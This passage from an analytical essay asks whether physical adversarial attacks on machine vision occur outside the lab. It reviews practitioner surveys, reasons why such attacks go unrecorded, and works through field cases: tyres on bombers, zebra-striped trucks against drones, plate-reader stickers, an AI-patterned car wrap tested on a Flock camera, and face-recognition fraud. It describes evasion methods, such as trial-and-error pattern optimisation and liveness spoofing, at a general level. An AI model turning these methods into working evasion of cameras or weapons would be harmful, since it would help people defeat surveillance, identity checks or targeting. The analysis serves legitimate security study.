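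Another weakness of the sample is that it contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A highly effective adversarial example would cause the detector to classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, so the sample would have excluded it.

None of this is evidence about physical attacks. A phisher edits a digital image, which no camera has to photograph, and can try thousands of versions at little risk, so optimised attacks are much easier in phishing than on a road. If they are uncommon even among phishers, their rarity on signs and clothing is less surprising, but criminals who attack cars or cameras may behave differently.

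### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can reach incidents that never became public. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, speaking to both a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security. They went through a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six and ordinary adversarial examples two. Physical adversarial examples got none. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to choose one.)

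The zero is weak evidence of how often physical attacks happen, because the question was about potential damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies and five were in healthcare. One security analyst said their main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

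For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues recruited 139 practitioners through personal contacts, online communities and direct messages, and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. Of these, nine gave no usable details, six described data breaches, four described conventional attacks such as the theft of computing power, and five described attacks on machine learning itself. Two of those five attacks were poisoning, including a case in which workers who feared automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

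The other three were evasion, meaning that an input had misled a trained model. One involved job seekers gaming a recruitment system. The remaining two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to "dangerous path planning", but both respondents who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them intentionally. The errors could have been attacks that nobody identified, or ordinary mistakes that the respondents mentioned because the survey asked about circumvention.

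The same ambiguity appeared elsewhere in the survey. Six people who considered evasion relevant to their work did not regard it as a security problem, and one attributed it to a badly fitted model. Only 5.7% of the sample, about eight people, worked for computer vision organisations. The survey shows that practitioners encounter attacks on machine learning that never reach the press, but it found no confirmed physical attack and included few people who would have seen one.

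A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access: the training data, the inputs to the finished model, its outputs, or the model itself. It also asked whether respondents had encountered an attack and how likely they thought they were to notice one, but the main findings concern access. All six types of attack studied, including evasion, were possible against some systems in use, but researchers often assumed more access than outsiders normally have. For example, published black-box evasion attacks tended to need more queries than real systems would allow.

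These results support the view that many published attacks would be hard to carry out on a product. They apply less well to physical attacks, because anyone can put an object in front of a public camera without permission to query the model. The attacker gets no feedback, though, unless they buy the same car and test the attack on it.

### Why an attack might leave no record

For an attack to appear in an incident database, someone must notice that the system failed, trace the failure to deliberate tampering, and report it publicly. Many attacks would go unnoticed. If a patch stops a camera from detecting a person, the system records no detection and raises no alarm, just as it would for an empty street, so the failure stays hidden unless somebody reviews the video.

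Investigators may not recognise an adversarial attack as the cause of a crash. If a car runs a stop sign, there are ordinary explanations such as glare, a distracted driver or a software fault, and a road crew may have cleaned the sign by the time anyone suspects it. The software's owner may not be able to help much either. In interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, 22 of the 25 organisations that answered said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on those systems.

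Official crash data have a similar gap. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Because the order covers only crashes, it misses attacks that make a car brake unnecessarily or display the wrong speed limit without causing a crash. Even after a crash, the report would mention tampering only if somebody suspected it, and a form without a question about altered signs or road markings would not prompt anyone to check.

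Organizations that discover an attack may keep quiet about it. A carmaker might fear lawsuits, a recall or imitators. An army whose drones had attacked decoys would not want the enemy to know. One person declined to take part in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, citing confidentiality. Outsiders who discover a problem may also have nowhere to report it. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 96 had no channel for reporting security flaws, though these were mostly software companies.

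### How many attacks could be missing

It is possible to calculate how many attacks could have happened without anyone recording one. Suppose a fleet of cars makes N trips, and let r be the probability that a trip includes an attack that somebody recognises. If trips are independent, the probability of recognising none at all is (1 − r)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

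(1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05

For small r, the left side is close to e^(−rN). Taking logarithms gives rN ≈ 3.0, so:

r ≈ 3/N

After 100 million trips with no recognised attack, the rate of such attacks is at most about 3 in 100 million trips. If the true rate were higher, the chance of recording none would be less than 5%.

But r counts only recognised attacks. If people recognise a share d of all attacks, and p is the true rate per trip, then r = d·p and the bound on the true rate is:

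p ≈ 3/(dN)

The value of d is the chance that someone notices the failure multiplied by the chance that they then identify it as an attack. If people notice half of all failures and correctly identify 2% of those as attacks, d is 1%. The table gives the bound for 100 million trips, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Share of attacks recognised (d) | Upper bound per million trips | Attacks that could have occurred |
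|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1% | 3 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 300 | 30,000 |

With d at 1%, the bound is 3 attacks per million trips. That rate is low, but it still allows for up to 300 attacks. Nobody has measured d. The bound rises without limit as d approaches zero, and at zero a clean record would give no information about the attack rate, however many trips it covered.

Small samples set only a loose upper limit on how common attacks are, even if every attack in them is recognized. If Apruzzese and colleagues classified all 100 phishing pages correctly, up to about 3% of such pages could still come from gradient-based attacks. If none of the roughly eight computer-vision respondents in the 2022 survey had seen a deliberate attack, as many as 31% of similar practitioners could still have seen one.

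The assumption that trips are independent also matters, because one altered sign affects every vulnerable car that passes it, so attacks would come in clusters. Suppose each affected trip has a 1% chance of leading someone to discover the stickers. After 200 affected trips, the chance that someone has discovered them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An altered sign that stays up is therefore much harder to keep secret than a patch held up once and taken away. The chance of discovery is lower if every driver makes the same wrong guess, for instance that the car has a software fault.

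### Attacks that could and could not stay hidden

The value of d must vary widely between kinds of attack. It should be high for sabotage that causes repeated crashes, because several crashes at the same junction would draw investigators there, and the altered sign might still be standing. The Belfer Center's scenario, in which tape on stop signs brings transport in large cities to a halt, could not have happened unnoticed. Terrorists usually want publicity. An extortionist has to convince the victim that the threat is real, although the victim may then pay and say nothing.

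Driverless taxis also attract a lot of attention. Atherton's list of incidents for mid-2026 includes a Waymo that drove onto light-rail tracks, prompting its passenger to get out, and a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter. The press covers mishaps this small, so a series of robotaxi crashes would make the news, and the companies would have strong reasons to find the cause. For this kind of sabotage, the lack of reports is good evidence that it has been very rare or has not happened.

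An attack that caused a single crash of a privately owned car might go unrecognized, because an investigator could easily blame the driver. An attack with minor effects, such as unnecessary braking or a wrong speed limit on the dashboard, might also go unrecognized, because drivers see such errors anyway and have little reason to suspect an attack.

Attacks used for self-concealment are the easiest to miss. A person who gets past a face-recognition camera, or a driver whose number plate a camera misreads, has good reason to keep quiet, and the operator may never learn that it happened. Most of what is known about these attackers comes from those who were caught when police officers or other people saw them directly, and from those who chose to talk about it.

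## Documented cases in the field

The best-documented candidates for a field case come from the war in Ukraine, where satellites and soldiers' phones photograph military equipment. Most of the others come from Americans who object to surveillance cameras. The evidence that somebody meant to mislead a machine is usually much better than the evidence that the machine then made a mistake.

### Tyres on bombers

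On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across its wings and upper fuselage. Engels-2 is about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, and Ukraine had already attacked it many times with long-range drones. Tu-160 bombers at the same base and a Su-34 combat jet were also seen covered with tyres.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* explains the tyres as a way to confuse the cameras, called seekers, that guide some missiles over the last part of their flight, though some observers took the tyres for padding against explosions. These seekers compare the scene ahead with a stored library of targets. They send out no signal and radio jamming doesn't affect them, so a defender may try to change how the target looks instead. This explanation fits the timing, since Ukraine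 had begun receiving Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which have infrared seekers, and at about the time the tyres appeared it started using a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly has one too.

The theory gained support in September 2024 from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East. At a think-tank event on AI, Moore gave the example of searching overhead pictures for a plane. If there are tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

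Moore's quoted remarks don't confirm what the tyres were for, although The War Zone took them as confirmation. Moore was describing vision models in general, while arguing that soldiers should be able to retrain such models themselves, and cited no Russian order, particular missile or missed strike. Moore called the tyres the "classic unclassified example", which may mean there are classified examples.

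The tyres also may not have been aimed at machine learning. A seeker can match shapes against a stored picture without a trained network, and tyres meant to defeat such a seeker would be camouflage against a machine but not an adversarial example. Nobody has said publicly which software the tyres were supposed to defeat.

Russia also tried the opposite, painting outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac beside the real ones at Engels-2. A submarine's silhouette with a fake conning tower appeared at a naval base. These decoys are appearing attacks if a machine takes them for targets, but they might equally fool a human analyst looking at satellite pictures.

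The tyres are probably a field case. An army at war used them for its own ends, placing them in front of the sensors of weapons in use. Their purpose is an inference, though a good one, and no public evidence shows that they caused any missile to miss.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian supply trucks painted in black-and-white stripes began circulating on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in at least two patterns, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered nearly everything, including the wheels, and in some cases seemed to be just white over the usual dark green.

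The style resembles the "dazzle" camouflage of the First World War, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917. Submarine crews aimed by estimating a ship's speed and heading from visual cues such as the height of its masts. Dazzle's clashing shapes made those estimates harder without hiding the ship.

The trucks' likely attacker is the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since spring 2026. The Kyiv Independent puts its cost at $5,000, its range at up to 200 km and its warhead at 5 kg, and describes its targeting as semi-autonomous. Ukraine uses it to hunt supply vehicles far behind the front, where trucks had been fairly safe.

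The evidence of intent is more direct here than it was for the tyres, because Russians stated the purpose. According to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a Russian military blogger captioned one photograph "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", and another post named the Hornet. Bloggers are not the Russian army, but these were sympathetic to it and had no obvious reason to invent the story. It is also hard to think of another reason to paint zebra stripes on a military truck.

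Zebra stripes painted on Russian military trucks could in principle confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained that Russian trucks look much alike, so a model learns to recognise them partly by their usual colours and markings. A striped truck may be too different from the training pictures for the model to recognise it. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin called this pushing the vehicles "out of distribution". The painters don't have to compute a pattern from the drone's software, but they have no assurance that a pattern chosen without doing so will work.

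How much the paint would help depends on what the software does during an attack. The Hornet's software can pick out possible targets, an operator confirms or changes the choice, and the drone then flies at the target. Paint might keep the software from flagging the truck, or make the drone lose track of it during the final approach. But stripes are a handicap while the operator is choosing, because a person watching the video would notice a zebra-striped truck sooner than a green one. Newdick suggests that the Russians mainly wanted to defeat the software's search for targets. One operator can supervise several Hornets at once and may look closely only at what the software flags, so a truck that the software misses could escape even though a person has the final say.

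Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, said that strikes are "always authorized by a human", though it has good reason not to advertise any ability to strike without one. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet may be able to find and hit targets without a human, in which case the paint would matter more.

In Modern Ghana's article, Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, pointed out another weakness of paint. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect an engine's heat whatever colour the bonnet is. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, added that the result would depend on how a drone combines the two kinds of camera and on whether the paint reduces the heat the truck gives off.

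### Whether the stripes worked

Speaking on Army TV on 3 June 2026, a few days after the first photographs, the Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk dismissed the stripes. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." This was a prediction, and he gave no figures to support it. He would also have been unlikely to admit on television that cheap paint was defeating Ukraine's drones.

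The doubts on the Russian side are more notable because they go against the speaker's own interest. One of the bloggers who reported the paint thought it was unlikely to affect modern drone software, but added that "only actual combat experience will tell for sure".

UNITED24 Media later reported that the Russian military was disguising supply trucks as civilian vehicles. That could mean the stripes had failed, or only that the Russians were trying several things at once, as they have with cages, nets and spikes on their armour. A civilian disguise has the advantage of fooling the operator as well as the software.

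Determining whether the stripes make trucks harder for drones to find would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks used the same roads, and what share of each the drones found. Videos of burning striped trucks would not be enough, because they show only successful strikes. Neither army has published such a comparison.

On the evidence so far, the trucks are the clearest probable field case of the war. The purpose is fairly plain and the target is a weapon in use, but the effect is unknown.

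### How long a pattern lasts

Even if the stripes worked at first, they may not have worked for long. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, written for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that AI experts, including Humphreys, expect any vivid pattern to have a short life. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, quotes the prediction that "any specific paint job would have a brief shelf life", because the drone's makers could retrain the model on thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles.

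Moore had described the same contest in 2024 but was much less sure that the side with the AI would win. If retraining took six months and the enemy swapped the tyres for something else the next day, the programmers would have spent "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain".

The two views differ mainly over speed. Let R be the number of days it takes to retrain the model after a new pattern appears, and P the number of days it then takes to repaint the trucks in another. Each pattern works for R days, and then nothing works for P days. The share of the time during which the trucks have some protection is therefore

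R / (R + P)

Moore's figures of about 180 days to retrain the model and one day to change the disguise give a share of 99%. If retraining took a week and repainting a fleet took a month, the share would be 19%. Neither side has published its real figures. The formula also assumes that each new pattern is fully effective on its first day and that training on earlier patterns doesn't help the model with new ones. A model trained on stripes, swirls and spots might stop relying on paint, and new patterns would then no longer fool it.

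An army that paints only three trucks gives the enemy few pictures to train on but leaves the rest of its fleet unprotected. Painting the whole fleet supplies the thousands of pictures that Humphreys mentions. The enemy can also make artificial pictures, since, as Newdick notes, developers can train such software quickly in a digital environment.

Retraining could even make the painted trucks easier to find. Newdick points out that Ukraine could teach a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on stripes might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

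### Plate readers and a clear sticker

Outside the war, people contest licence plate readers more actively than any other use of machine vision. Flock Safety, the American company at the centre of the dispute, operates more than 120,000 across the United States, according to the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Police use them to search for particular vehicles, and critics object that they also record where everyone else has driven.

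Campaigners have been designing patterns against plate readers for some years. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes clothes that the designer Kate Rose showed at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The clothes carry pictures of number plates, some of which spell out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects privacy. If a shirt like this works, the camera records plates that belong to no car, which makes it an appearing attack. It doesn't hide the wearer's own car, so it is closer to sabotage than to self-concealment.

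Benn Jordan, a journalist and critic of the cameras, took a less conspicuous approach with a clear sticker for the plate. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the sticker leaves the plate legible to people but scrambles what the software reads. The article gives no success rate. It adds that an unreadable plate may not be enough to hide a car, since Flock says its software can identify a vehicle by make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and decals.

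Jordan was demonstrating a weakness, so his sticker is not a field case. It would be one if a driver put it on a car to avoid being tracked, and in Florida that would probably be illegal. Since October 2025 the state has banned coatings and coverings that interfere with recording a number plate, though the ban has been challenged in court. Convictions under it would be weak evidence about adversarial patterns, because the law applies equally to sprays and tinted covers that simply make a plate hard to see. The law also gives anyone using an optimised sticker another reason not to disclose it.

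Drivers would also have trouble telling whether a sticker worked, because the cameras often make errors anyway. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that Flock cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time, according to the town. It also cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false alarms.

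In Roseville, where the rate of correct readings may have been unusually low, about seven plates in ten went unread or misread without a sticker. A driver who passed a camera unidentified would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether a sticker worked. If a sticker halved the rate of correct readings, from 29% to 14.5%, a tester would need about 120 passes with the sticker and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The tester would also need access to the camera's records. The police would have trouble detecting tampering too, because misread plates are too common to raise suspicion.

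### The wrapped Toyota

The most ambitious attempt to beat plate readers with an optimised pattern is noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City. It began as a small test lab for defeating individual detectors and grew into a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error which actions score well. The program generates a pattern and runs detection software on an object covered with it. If the software still identifies the object, the program adjusts the pattern and tries again.

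TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports about 31 million tests in a year, an average of roughly one per second. That is too fast for driving a real car past a camera, so these were digital tests, and they provide no more evidence about performance on the street than the digital tests of 2016 did.

Swearingen told reporters that the patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems "associated with" Flock readers, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Jalopnik was wrong to infer from this that the patterns could fool the cameras themselves, because a company may retrain an open-source detector or surround it with other software. Swearingen may also have used different patterns to defeat different detectors. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are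 everywhere* (2026), he called defeating a single model "a solved problem for me" and said the goal was now to find one pattern that works on many at once. A person on the street needs such a pattern because they seldom know which model a camera uses.

The first public test on a real Flock camera took place at Def Con on 7 August 2026. Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube motoring channel, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past the camera. The camera recorded the car but reportedly did not classify it as one. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, but Carscoops noted that this was a single test and that the video had not yet been released.

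When Donut Media's video appeared, at about the start of September, the result looked less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes what happened in three set-ups:

| Toyota Yaris | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with over 90% confidence that it was a vehicle |
| Body wrapped | Still detected; at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect |
| Body and windows wrapped | Camera did not trigger |

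According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence score for a car is at least 75%. The pattern therefore had to lower the score by some 15 points, not hide the car completely, but it failed to do so when applied only to the body. Carscoops attributes the failure to the other features Flock's cameras use, such as the wheels and the heat signature. Another, simpler reason may be that the pattern has to work for the car's whole approach if the camera takes its picture as soon as the score passes the threshold. The same requirement applies to patterns used against cars that memorise signs.

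Covering the windows worked, but the driver couldn't see out of them. The car would also be very easy for police to describe over the radio.

The wrap is a demonstration rather than a field case, but unlike the tyres and trucks, it has a measured effect on a commercial product, with an uncovered car for comparison. The number of passes is unknown, and the testers had information about the camera's confidence that a driver on the road wouldn't have. Still, a pattern developed on open-source software affected a Flock camera, at least on a car wrapped from end to end.

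### Clothes that people can buy

Swearingen is also selling the patterns on T-shirts, sweatshirts, neck gaiters, stickers and patches. He launched a Kickstarter campaign for them in the week of Def Con, hoping to raise $5,000. According to Fast Company Middle East, the campaign raised more than $40,000, and each product would come in a run of 50, with every pattern generated for one buyer. The five products would total about 250 items.

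The project keeps its runs small and its patterns individual in response to the problem that the Russian trucks face. Swearingen also keeps the strongest patterns off the project's website so that camera companies cannot train their models on them. This can only delay the training, because the patterns don't stop a camera from recording, and anyone who wears one in front of a camera gives its operator a picture to train on.

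The money is evidence that some people like the idea, but not that anyone has relied on the clothes to avoid a camera. Some buyers may want a conversation piece or wish to support the research, and others may want to be seen objecting. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a commentator, Bell, who says that "none of these products are tried and tested" but that fashion is also "a visible sign of resistance". A person who wears the shirt as a protest is addressing other people, and it doesn't matter much to the protest whether the camera is fooled. That wearer therefore lacks the purpose required for a field case.

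Schneier worries about buyers who expect adversarial clothing to work, and calls it "mostly security theater". Without serious testing there is no reason to trust it, and even a garment that passed would have to be tested again whenever the software changed. The clothes that Zhang and colleagues tested, for example, worked poorly against a version of the detector they were not designed for.

A reader of Schneier's blog recalled McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without any visible disguise and could not believe it when the police identified him from the security tapes. "But I wore the juice," he told them, apparently believing that lemon juice made his face invisible to video cameras. Informants recognised him, and no machine-learning model was involved. But the case shows that evidence of someone's intention to fool a camera does not prove that the method works.

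Swearingen's own motive was self-concealment. He told reporters that he had felt uneasy about attending a protest the year before because cameras might track the people there. Wearing a noRecognition shirt to a protest to avoid being tracked would be a field case with an optimised pattern, but none of the reports describes anyone doing so.

### Fraud against face recognition

Criminals have a clearer reason to fool face recognition, since impersonating someone can let them open a bank account. Whether such a fraud is a physical adversarial attack depends on how the attacker gets past the identity check. In a typical remote check, a camera records the applicant, a liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, and a matcher compares the face with a stored photograph.

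An attacker who holds a victim's photograph up to the camera is making a physical attack on the liveness check. The matcher still works correctly, because the face in the photograph is the victim's. A realistic mask works in a similar way, although a poor likeness would also have to get past the matcher. If the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video straight into the software, the same models may fail, but nothing physical has changed in front of a sensor. When a fraudster submits a forged identity card with their own picture on it, the face models make no error, because the card and the camera image show the same person, and the fraud succeeds because the system accepts the card as genuine.

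The fraud at the Chinese tax office that Raff and colleagues reviewed was a physical field case only if the perpetrators showed their animated photographs to a camera instead of injecting them digitally. The target was in use, the motive was plain, and the machine clearly made a mistake, so on those points the evidence is better than for any of the military cases. The fraud was worth the same either way, so criminals have no reason to prefer the physical route when the digital one is available.

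Neither version needs an adversarial pattern like those Sharif and colleagues printed on spectacle frames, because a fraudster who already has a good moving image of the victim can use that instead.

### Traffic cones and saws

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis in commercial service by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This was the nearest thing to a campaign of sabotage against driverless cars. The protesters used a physical object in view of the sensors but no adversarial pattern.

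It is much less clear that the protesters deceived the cars. A cone on the bonnet is a real cone, and a detector that reports one is correct. The software may have wrongly placed the cone in the road ahead, which would make the protest a crude appearing attack. But it may have detected that something was on the car and stopped, as its designers would want. The protesters took advantage of a cautious rule, which would have served their purpose whether or not any model made a mistake. The cones are therefore a case of real sabotage that falls outside the definition, or at best on its edge. The stop-sign shirt that a videomaker used to stop Waymo's taxis probably did deceive the cars, but its purpose was demonstration rather than sabotage.

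Some opponents of plate readers have attacked the cameras themselves. NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reviewed local news reports and found vandalism against Flock cameras in at least 36 states. People have stolen the cameras, sawn them down, driven into them, shot at them and covered them in paint and stickers. Putting a sticker over the lens is a physical attack, but it blocks the camera's view without causing the system to misread an image.

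These incidents show that many people are willing to commit crimes to stop a machine-vision system from working, which makes it hard to argue that nobody has a motive. They also show that local newspapers report such crimes. But a sawn-off pole is much easier to notice than a misread plate, so the comparison can't show that optimised stickers are rare.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Actor | Aim | Method | Evidence of effect | Field case? |
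|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Russian forces | Self-concealment | Crude | General statement by a US official | Probable |
| Striped trucks | Russian forces | Self-concealment | Apparently crude | None published | Probable |
| Clear plate sticker | Journalist | Demonstration | Made to defeat plate-reading software | Reported, without a rate | No |
| Wrapped Toyota | Researcher and video channel | Demonstration | Optimised | Camera missed the car only with its windows covered | No |
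| noRecognition clothes | Buyers | Unknown | Optimised | Digital tests | No known use |
| Tax-office fraud | Criminals | Impersonation | Animated photographs | $77 million obtained | Only if the video went through a camera |
| Cones on robotaxis | Protesters | Sabotage | Crude | Cars stopped | Doubtful, since the cone was real |
| Vandalised plate readers | Opponents of surveillance | Sabotage | Crude | Cameras destroyed or blinded | No |

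Both probable field cases are self-concealment by an army that could lose a bomber or a truck if a machine recognised it. There are only two, and they were noticed partly because they involve large objects that anyone can photograph. A count that included unnoticed attacks would probably lean further towards self-concealment.

Although millions of optimised patterns have been computed, they appear in the table only as demonstrations and merchandise. The people with the strongest reasons to fool a machine have used tyres, house-painting methods and stolen photographs. The trucks could conceivably be an exception, since photographs don't show whether somebody tested the swirls against a captured drone's software before painting them. But they do show bold shapes in white paint, which any soldier could have applied after hearing about dazzle camouflage, and none of the experts whom reporters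 consulted described the paint as anything more refined.

The cones and the broken cameras were real sabotage, but neither depended on making a model misidentify something. None of these cases is a confirmed act of sabotage in which an adversarial pattern led to an injury, which is what the forecasts of 2018 and 2019 described.

If one of these attacks leads to an injury, it may well be by accident. Marijan warned that a drone that has learned to look for stripes could mistake a delivery van's logo for them. Disguising supply trucks as civilian vehicles creates a similar danger for real civilian vehicles nearby, because the more often the disguise works, the less reason a drone's operator has to trust that an ordinary-looking truck is civilian.

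## What attackers would gain and pay

Protesters stopped robotaxis with traffic cones and Russian forces covered bombers with tyres, even though researchers had for years been publishing patterns optimised to fool machine vision. One explanation is that attackers compare the methods available to them, and an optimised pattern seldom achieves the most for the money and effort required.

The comparison fits into one formula. Let p be the probability that an attack works and G what the attacker gains if it does. C is the cost of preparing the attack and carrying it out, q is the probability of getting caught, and F is the penalty. The expected return is

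V = p·G − C − q·F

The attacker goes ahead only if V is above zero and higher than the V of the best alternative. G can include non-monetary gains, such as publicity or keeping a truck from being destroyed that day. Laboratory experiments and product tests measure only p.

### A sticker and a plain cover

Suppose a driver could save $2,500 a year (an invented figure) by keeping toll cameras from reading the car's number plate. The driver could buy a sticker optimised to fool the cameras, which leaves the plate legible to people, or a plain cover that hides it.

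| | Optimised sticker | Plain cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working | 60% | 80% |
| Cost | $50 | $30 |
| Chance of a $500 fine | 5% | 20% |
| Expected saving | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Expected fine | $25 | $100 |
| Expected return | $1,425 | $1,870 |

The sticker would save the driver money on tolls, but the driver has no reason to buy it because the cover returns $445 more. If the sticker worked only one time in 15, the rate at which published hiding attacks succeeded on commercial cars in the car park test, it would still return about $92, and a driver with no alternative might use it. A better alternative is therefore enough to deter attackers even when an attack is cheap and the gain is large, though a low success rate may not be.

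Cheaper patterns would not change the driver's choice, since even a free sticker would return only $1,475. Higher tolls would increase the cover's advantage, because it works more often. The sticker becomes the better choice if the fine rises above about $3,470, because the police notice the cover four times as often. It is also the better choice if the toll company cuts the cover's success rate below about 62%. This reasoning suggests that optimised attacks would spread after a crackdown on crude ones.

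### Attacks that work but do not pay

Some attacks are not worth making even when there is no cheaper alternative. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) asks why most internet users come to no harm although many ignore basic precautions. It cites a survey in which 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet criminals rob fewer than 20% of users.

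Security specialists often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. That is true when one determined attacker goes after one victim. But an internet criminal usually attacks a crowd, cannot tell in advance who is vulnerable, and pays for the failures as well as the successes. In slightly simplified notation, the expected return from attacking N people is

U = (1 − s) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

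Here pᵢ is the probability that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the criminal would gain from that person, and C(N) is the cost of reaching all N people. The term s is the probability that someone else, such as a bank that spots a strange transfer, undoes the fraud.

Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. A criminal would then get into one account for every million people attacked. A method this simple would attract others, and if 100 criminals tried it, they would all break into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account held $100, each criminal would make an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. Careless customers escape because there are too few of them to make the search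 profitable.

Someone who puts a patch beside a road has a similar problem, because most passing cars may not have the vulnerable model. There is also the cost of being there. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

Unlike phishing emails, attacks that require the criminal to get close to each victim don't meet this condition, and Herley expects few of them to be profitable.

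An altered road sign falls somewhere in between, since one visit can affect every vulnerable car that passes. But making a stranger's car brake earns the attacker no money and gives them nothing to sell. Herley stresses that criminals often find it harder to turn access into money than to get access. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to pass the money on in a form that cannot be reversed, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers.

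The criminal could pick victims more carefully, but that is hard when profitable targets are rare. Let d be the share of possible targets that would be profitable, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the criminal to break even. The criminal needs a visible clue that is about T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For attacks by someone close enough to spy on a screen or keyboard, Herley guesses that d is about 1 in 100,000. If one attack in 20 must succeed, the clue has to be 5,000 times as common among profitable targets. Even after decades of medical research, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to flag a woman with breast cancer as a woman without it.

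### Cruder ways to the same end

Gilmer and colleagues, who work in machine learning, examined the scenarios that researchers had used to justify work on tiny perturbations. For each one, they asked whether an attacker with that goal would choose such a method. They also looked for a real product that an attacker could defeat only with a change people cannot see, and found no compelling example. Their best-known case is the stop sign, which anyone can cover or knock over, and attackers in several of the other scenarios also have easier methods.

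An adversarial number plate is meant to avoid traffic-camera fines, but if the software misreads the plate, a person looks at the photograph and reads it correctly. A clear spray that overexposes the picture, a retractable cover or fake mud would defeat the person too. At a checkpoint where the attacker has to pass for somebody on a list, patterned spectacles might fool the camera, but a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well. A cheque could be altered so that a cash machine reads a larger sum, but the mismatch would be obvious to a bank clerk, and the bank would reverse the payment sooner than it would with an ordinary forgery.

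In all of these cases a person checks the machine's work, so an attack must fool the person too. This argument is weaker where nobody checks. A toll company may review every unreadable plate to collect the toll, but police are unlikely to recheck every plate that a roadside reader gets wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues also accept that a subtle change can be easier to deny and can stay in use longer. These advantages could be large. If the chance of discovery is the same on every use, the expected number of uses is one divided by that chance. A cover that works 80% of the time and has a 10% chance of discovery on each use would last ten uses on average and succeed in eight. A sticker that works 60% of the time and has a 1% chance of discovery on each use would last 100 uses and succeed in 60. These figures are also invented, and nobody has published real ones for either device. The toll example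 favours the cover because it includes the risk of a fine only once a year.

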